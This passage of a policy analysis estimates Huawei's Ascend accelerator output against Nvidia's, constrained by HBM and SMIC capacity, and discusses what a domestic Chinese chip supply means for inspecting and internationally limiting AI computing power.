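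gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT moves more wafers to HBM and improves its yields. Epoch AI uses Wang and colleagues' forecast of CXMT's HBM capacity and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip companies compete for the supply.

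Nvidia gets more computing power from each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's 2028 chip, Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. With a terabyte per chip, the same memory supply would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and the total gap would shrink to roughly 25 times. Epoch AI also measures output in memory bandwidth, and by that measure the gap falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028.

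This case understates what China could make with its own memory, because it excludes the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that use no HBM. If their memory is also Chinese, chips with Chinese memory total about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and the gap is 46-fold.

More memory alone would still leave Huawei well behind Nvidia. In Epoch AI's extreme case for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic HBM supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

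### How recent news changes the estimate

Chinese HBM seems to have arrived too late for part of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which includes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with memory from CXMT and XMC. Epoch AI assumes five months from HBM wafer to finished accelerator, so wafers that CXMT started in November would end up in Ascends around April 2027.

Huawei began deploying the 950DT in 2026, so it had some suitable memory, perhaps from CXMT's small-scale production or from abroad. Even if it made none of those 240,000 chips, its total would fall only from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's total. That would change the 73-fold memory gap but not the main conclusion.

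The outlook for 2027 is better. If Morgan Stanley's estimate of a 40% yield is right, CXMT would get 60% more working stacks from the same wafers than at the 25% yield Wang and colleagues estimated in June. Digital Today reported plans to use 60,000 wafers a month for HBM, twice the figure in Epoch AI's model. Together, these increases would roughly triple the supply, but the wafer figure is only a plan, which is weaker evidence than finished stacks.

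Huawei has also moved up the launch of the Ascend 960DT by three quarters, to early 2027 (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit throughput per chip to widen to 17.5 times in 2027, comparing Rubin with the Ascend 950. Rubin's lead over the 960DT would be about 8.75 times.

While HBM is scarce, moving it from Huawei's 950DT to the newer 960DT would reduce the total computing power of the chips Huawei can make. The 960DT has twice the throughput of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 950DT's 96-gigabyte version, so it provides a third less computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Customers might still prefer the 960DT for its bandwidth.

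### How other estimates compare

The table shows estimates of how many Ascends Huawei makes or ships in a year.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | – |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
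| IDC, 2026 | 812,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

Huawei itself also expected 1.5 million for 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. The match does not independently confirm the number, because Huawei benefits from appearing able to deliver and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is speculative.

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, designed the high case to be implausibly favourable to Huawei, but it proved almost exactly right for 2025. Even this case gives Huawei only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire and Epoch AI agree closely on Huawei's share for 2026, although their chip counts differ.

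Chinese estimates more often concern technology than volume. In March, Chinese industry leaders said the country was five to ten years behind overall. SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng's claim of 5nm-level performance sounds much better because he was describing the best chips, whereas an overall estimate also has to cover the machines that make them.

Epoch AI's model covers only Huawei, which shipped about half of China's accelerators in 2025. If the other Chinese designers' chips were as powerful on average and their share stayed the same, China's total for 2026 would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of Nvidia's. But Google, AMD and others also make accelerators outside China, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses only 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. The ratio of China's total to that of all companies outside China might therefore be close to the ratio of Huawei's to Nvidia's.

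Other Chinese designers could grow quickly. Cambricon's reported target of 500,000 accelerators for 2026 is more than four times what it shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware pointed out that to make that many, SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers and Cambricon would need enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Is memory or SMIC the bottleneck?

Patel and colleagues argue that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's output of AI chips. They estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, compared with 300,000 using only Chinese HBM. They also noted that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

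Liang and Li described competition for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity, which suggests that wafers, rather than memory, are limiting production. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reported. SMIC therefore cannot quickly increase deliveries when more memory arrives.

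A rough calculation supports the memory argument for Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies. If a fifth of the packages fail, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies. At the illustrative 35% yield used earlier, each wafer provides 50 working dies, so SMIC would have to start about 4,500 wafers a month, or about 8,000 at a 20% yield. Either figure is a small part of the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach at 7nm and below in 2026.

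But SMIC cannot use all of that capacity for Ascends, because only part of it runs the N+3 process and phones also need many wafers. Fifty million processors the size of the Kirin 9030 would take about 13,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield, and Huawei's new stacked phone chip uses 75% more silicon. The 5 million 910Cs in Patel and colleagues' scenario would take about 33,000 wafers a month at the reported 40% yield, more than half of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

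The 950PR is the best evidence that HBM is not the only limit on production. It uses no HBM, yet Huawei planned to make only 750,000 in 2026. Wafers, packaging, the supply of ordinary DRAM or customer demand must have limited that number. HBM probably determines how many 950DTs Huawei can make, while SMIC's capacity matters more for smaller designers that have to compete with Huawei for wafers.

Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the performance of each chip will matter more and the supply of memory will matter less. Huawei could respond by using more logic per gigabyte of HBM, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

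### Did China meet its Made in China 2025 targets?

Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's 2015 industrial plan, called for the country to supply 40% of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Commentators usually apply these targets to chips, although the plan did not define them that precisely.

China missed the first target by a wide margin on the usual measure. The market-research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 15.9% of the chips sold there in 2020, by value. Foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix owned many of those factories, and Chinese-owned companies made only 5.9% of the chips sold. TechInsights later put the share made in China at about 23% in 2023 and forecast about 27% for 2027, which would put the 2025 share at around 25%.

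Other definitions give very different results:

| Definition of self-sufficiency | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of chips made in China, by any company | About 23% | 2023 |
| Value of chips made by Chinese-owned companies | 5.9% | 2020 |
| Number of chips made in China, relative to domestic use | 64% | 2024 |
| Spending on chipmaking equipment | 23% | 2025 |
| Number of chipmaking machines installed | 35% | 2025 |
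| Number of AI accelerators sold in China | 41% | 2025 |

The 64% comes from official statistics for 2024, when China made about 451 billion chips, imported 549 billion and exported 298 billion, leaving 702 billion for domestic use. This measure counts a cheap power-management chip the same as an AI accelerator. Trade also distorts it, since many chips enter China only to be packaged and re-exported. In value, China imported $386 billion of chips that year and exported $160 billion.

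The accelerator share comes from IDC's figures of about 1.65 million domestic chips out of 4 million. It may rise quickly. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who expect it to reach 90%. But Beijing can raise this share by keeping Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong, even if Huawei makes no more Ascend chips. An accelerator with a TSMC die and Samsung memory also counts as Chinese in this figure.

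China did better with the narrower goal in its 2014 guidelines, since SMIC began making 14nm chips just before the 2020 deadline.

### Which forecasts were wrong?

American officials have underestimated China several times. In September 2023, shortly after Huawei launched the Mate 60, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said there was no evidence that China could make 7nm chips at scale. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Later estimates are about four times as high.

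Kessler's figure would be more plausible if it covered only chips with dies made in China, because the stock of TSMC dies was large enough for all of Huawei's 2025 accelerators. But Patel and colleagues already considered the figure far too low in September 2025. They estimated that SMIC could make dies for many more chips than Huawei had memory for.

Their own forecast for 2026 was also too low, partly because they did not foresee the 950PR and thought slower, non-HBM memory was unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference.

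Other forecasts were too optimistic about China. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but SemiAnalysis later put the figure at 265,000, and CRN Asia gives 290,000. CXMT missed its planned date for HBM3, and reports that Huawei would mass-produce chips with Chinese EUV machines in 2026 proved wrong.

Forecasters were most often too pessimistic when Huawei could redesign a product or use stockpiled foreign supplies. They were too optimistic about new machines and manufacturing processes, which take years of trial production to perfect. Huawei's early launch date for the 960DT is therefore more believable than any promise of large volumes. The chip needs far more HBM3E than CXMT has yet shown it can make.

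## What does a Chinese chip supply mean for international control of AI computing power?

A separate Chinese chip supply weakens the main way to limit a country's AI computing power from outside, denying it chips. It is less of a problem for an agreement that includes China, because Chinese chips still come from a few large factories that inspectors could visit. For now, outsiders lack a reliable count of those chips, and estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The United States and China set up an AI dialogue in September 2026 but had announced no limits on chips by early December.

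### Why governments might control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through chips. Chips are physical objects, so access to them is easier to restrict than access to data, algorithms or trained models. The argument rests on four premises, and a Chinese chip supply affects each one differently.

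Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chinese chips may make them easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 1.8 kW per chip, the same power would run about 5,600 Ascend 950DTs, which have the computing power of 2,800 H100s. A site small enough to stay hidden would therefore have less computing power if it used Chinese chips.

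Computing power can also be measured, so an agreement can set a numerical limit on it. This is still true of Chinese chips, though inspectors would have to check which grade of 950DT they were counting.

A Chinese chip supply most weakens the premise of excludability, which is that chips can be kept from a user. The United States can block a sale by Nvidia, but it cannot stop Huawei from supplying a Chinese laboratory, so a limit on Chinese-made chips needs China's consent.

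Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that TSMC made almost all advanced logic, three companies made HBM and only ASML made EUV machines. CXMT has since become a fourth volume producer of HBM, and SMIC makes the Ascend 950 without EUV. ASML's monopoly now limits the quality and number of accelerators China can make, but doesn't prevent China from making them.

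Even so, each of these steps has at most a handful of suppliers. By comparison, each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI* (2025).

### Is China's output too small to matter?

Huawei's 2026 accelerators provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. This gap is reassuring for anyone worried about which country has more computing power, but it matters less for an agreement that bans training runs above a fixed size.

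Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that include such a ban, with limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long two groups of Ascend 950s would take to reach each limit. The smaller group is the 1,024-chip cluster that Huawei rents out. The larger is the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ServerNews. I assume 34% utilisation, the level the Shenzhen team reached with 1,000 older Ascends, and 1 PFLOPS per chip at FP8.

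| Limit, in operations | 1,024 chips | 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 33 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 11 months | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 91 years | 7 months |

Utilisation would probably be lower with 160,000 chips. But the largest planned Chinese site could still exceed even the loosest limit within about a year, so an agreement of this kind would not work without China.

Small stocks of chips also become more dangerous over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

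### What inspectors would need to count

Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted rules for chip production. Monitoring would start in the chip factory and continue through sale, transfer and installation. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and a council could cap annual output so that no country built up enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a register of both the chips and the machines that make them, each with a unique identifier.

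For China, the inspectors would need at least three numbers:

- **Wafer starts.** These set an upper limit on the number of dies, but the yield matters too. A wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950 dies, and each chip needs two. With 10,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make dies for 1.7 million chips a year at a 20% yield, or 4.2 million at 50%. Inspectors would also have to know how many wafers went to phone processors.
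- **HBM output.** A 96 GB Ascend 950DT uses four stacks, so the number of stacks limits the number of chips. But counting HBM alone would miss the 950PR, which uses none and makes up half of Huawei's expected 2026 output.
- **Accelerator inventories.** China already has Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, and several years' worth of Ascends. Inspectors cannot watch past production, so they would have to rely on declarations, sales records and searches.

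The best place to count new chips is probably the packaging plant, where each accelerator becomes a finished unit that can carry a serial number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also proposes cameras in chip factories, interviews with employees and inventory audits.

### Could China's factories be inspected?

International control of AI computing power is still technically possible with a Chinese chip supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. The few known Chinese sites are SMIC's advanced lines, the plants linked to Huawei, and the memory factories of CXMT and XMC. Their number is growing, however, and SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong.

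Factory monitoring has a Cold War precedent. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could count missiles without learning how to build them. AI accelerators are much easier than missiles to carry out unnoticed, so inspectors would need to see more of a chip factory.

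That would be awkward for SMIC, whose yields are a commercial secret. A tour of its production lines would also show which foreign machines it has and which spare parts it lacks. Beijing could reasonably fear that Washington would use this information to design its next export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

A domestic industry also gives China more to offer in negotiations. A country that imports all its accelerators can promise not to buy more, but this concedes little because its suppliers could refuse to sell to it anyway. China can offer to cap its production, admit inspectors and refuse to supply countries outside the agreement. The last promise is valuable because an American refusal to sell achieves little if Huawei supplies the buyer instead.

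The same industry would make it easier for China to leave an agreement. Its factories would keep running for a while after foreign suppliers cut them off, though they would soon run short of Japanese photoresist. Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to make shared export controls robust against a member that later decides to break them.

### What outsiders can see now

Outsiders use satellite images, customs data, company accounts, teardowns and press leaks to estimate China's chip supply. Each source gives only partial information. For example, teardowns showed that TSMC had made the dies in some Ascend chips, but not how many dies Huawei had received. The table lists estimates from earlier sections and one new count.

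| Quantity | Estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafer starts at 7nm and below, 2026 | 60,000 a month | SMIC publishes no figure |
| CXMT wafer starts for HBM | 30,000 a month at the end of 2026; reported plans for 60,000 | Yield estimates range from 20% to 40% |
| Ascends made in 2025 | 200,000 to 812,000 | The lowest figure was an official American upper limit |
| Ascends made in 2026 | 1 million to 2 million | Depends on stockpiled and smuggled memory |
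| Accelerators in China | 1.12 million in total, or 4 million sold in 2025 alone | The counts must cover different chips |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the 1.12 million figure comes from an Epoch AI dataset of 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a government could locate more of the chips.

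The uncertainty is large compared with what a violator would need. The range for 2026 spans one million Ascend chips, or roughly 590,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's average rating. Koopmanschap and Barten say observers cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Chinese computing power abroad

Foreign customers can now use Huawei's Ascend chips without importing them. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service in China on 30 September 2026 and overseas on 30 November. TechNode reports that, according to Huawei, the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

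Each Ascend 950 cluster has up to 1,024 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). A cluster of that size has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8.2 million, two-thirds of the level at which the American rule of November 2026 would require a licence for a data centre using American chips to serve Chinese companies.

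The cluster for foreign users that began operating in November is in Shantou, on China's southern coast, next to a landing station for China Telecom's submarine cables. Users send their data to China and receive the model's output, a business that Chinese companies call "token export" (ServerNews). If each chip costs $20,000, even the project's whole budget of about $150 million would buy only 7,500 Ascend chips, equivalent to about 3,800 H100s.

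Exports of the chips themselves have been modest. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of its older 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, and the American warning about using Ascend chips anywhere in the world may deter foreign buyers.

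Renting out chips is better for arms control than exporting them. Barnett recommends that governments favour cloud access over sales to small buyers, because cloud access keeps the hardware in a few large data centres. A Chinese inspector could count the chips in Shantou, but counting 7,500 chips scattered across a dozen countries would require agreements with all of those countries.

The new American rule makes advanced American chips harder to buy in five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, which could increase foreign interest in Huawei. But Huawei announced its overseas launch two months before the rule, so the launch was not a response to it.

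### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. Their talks on AI guardrails in Beijing in May produced no signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international council with the power to cap chip production, as Scher and colleagues propose, would clearly be a form of global governance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up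 AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came days after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

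Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both end on 10 January 2027.

### Negotiate sooner or restrict harder?

Some researchers think China's progress makes cooperation more urgent. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that hardware controls work only while chipmaking remains concentrated, so the controls that take longest to develop, such as usage meters built into chips, must be ready before chipmaking spreads. Washington can require meters in Nvidia's chips, but it would need Beijing to require them in Huawei's.

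Restrictions may also speed up the change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI* warns that a regime that denies countries chips gives them a reason to build their own supply chains. Chinese commentators say the same of American controls, according to Asia Times (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the remote-access rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short term but hasten domestic alternatives.

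The opposite view is that restrictions become more valuable as China improves. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the concentrated supply chain an asset that governments should preserve with export controls on chipmaking machines. At a minimum, he would allow exports of these machines only to places likely to accept future inspections. With fewer machines, China would have fewer factories to inspect and fewer chips to hide. The controls also give Washington something to offer in negotiations, since China has already asked for relief from those on HBM.

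The case for restricting chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for restricting finished chips. Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of H200 chips even after Washington approved their sale, so selling China more chips would probably not end its effort to make its own. Controls on machines have slowed that effort, most clearly by keeping EUV lithography machines from SMIC.

These views are partly compatible. Barnett also wants the two governments to start telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their AI systems have become. The views would conflict if Beijing demanded chipmaking machines in return for inspections, because Washington would then have to help China make more chips to be able to count them.
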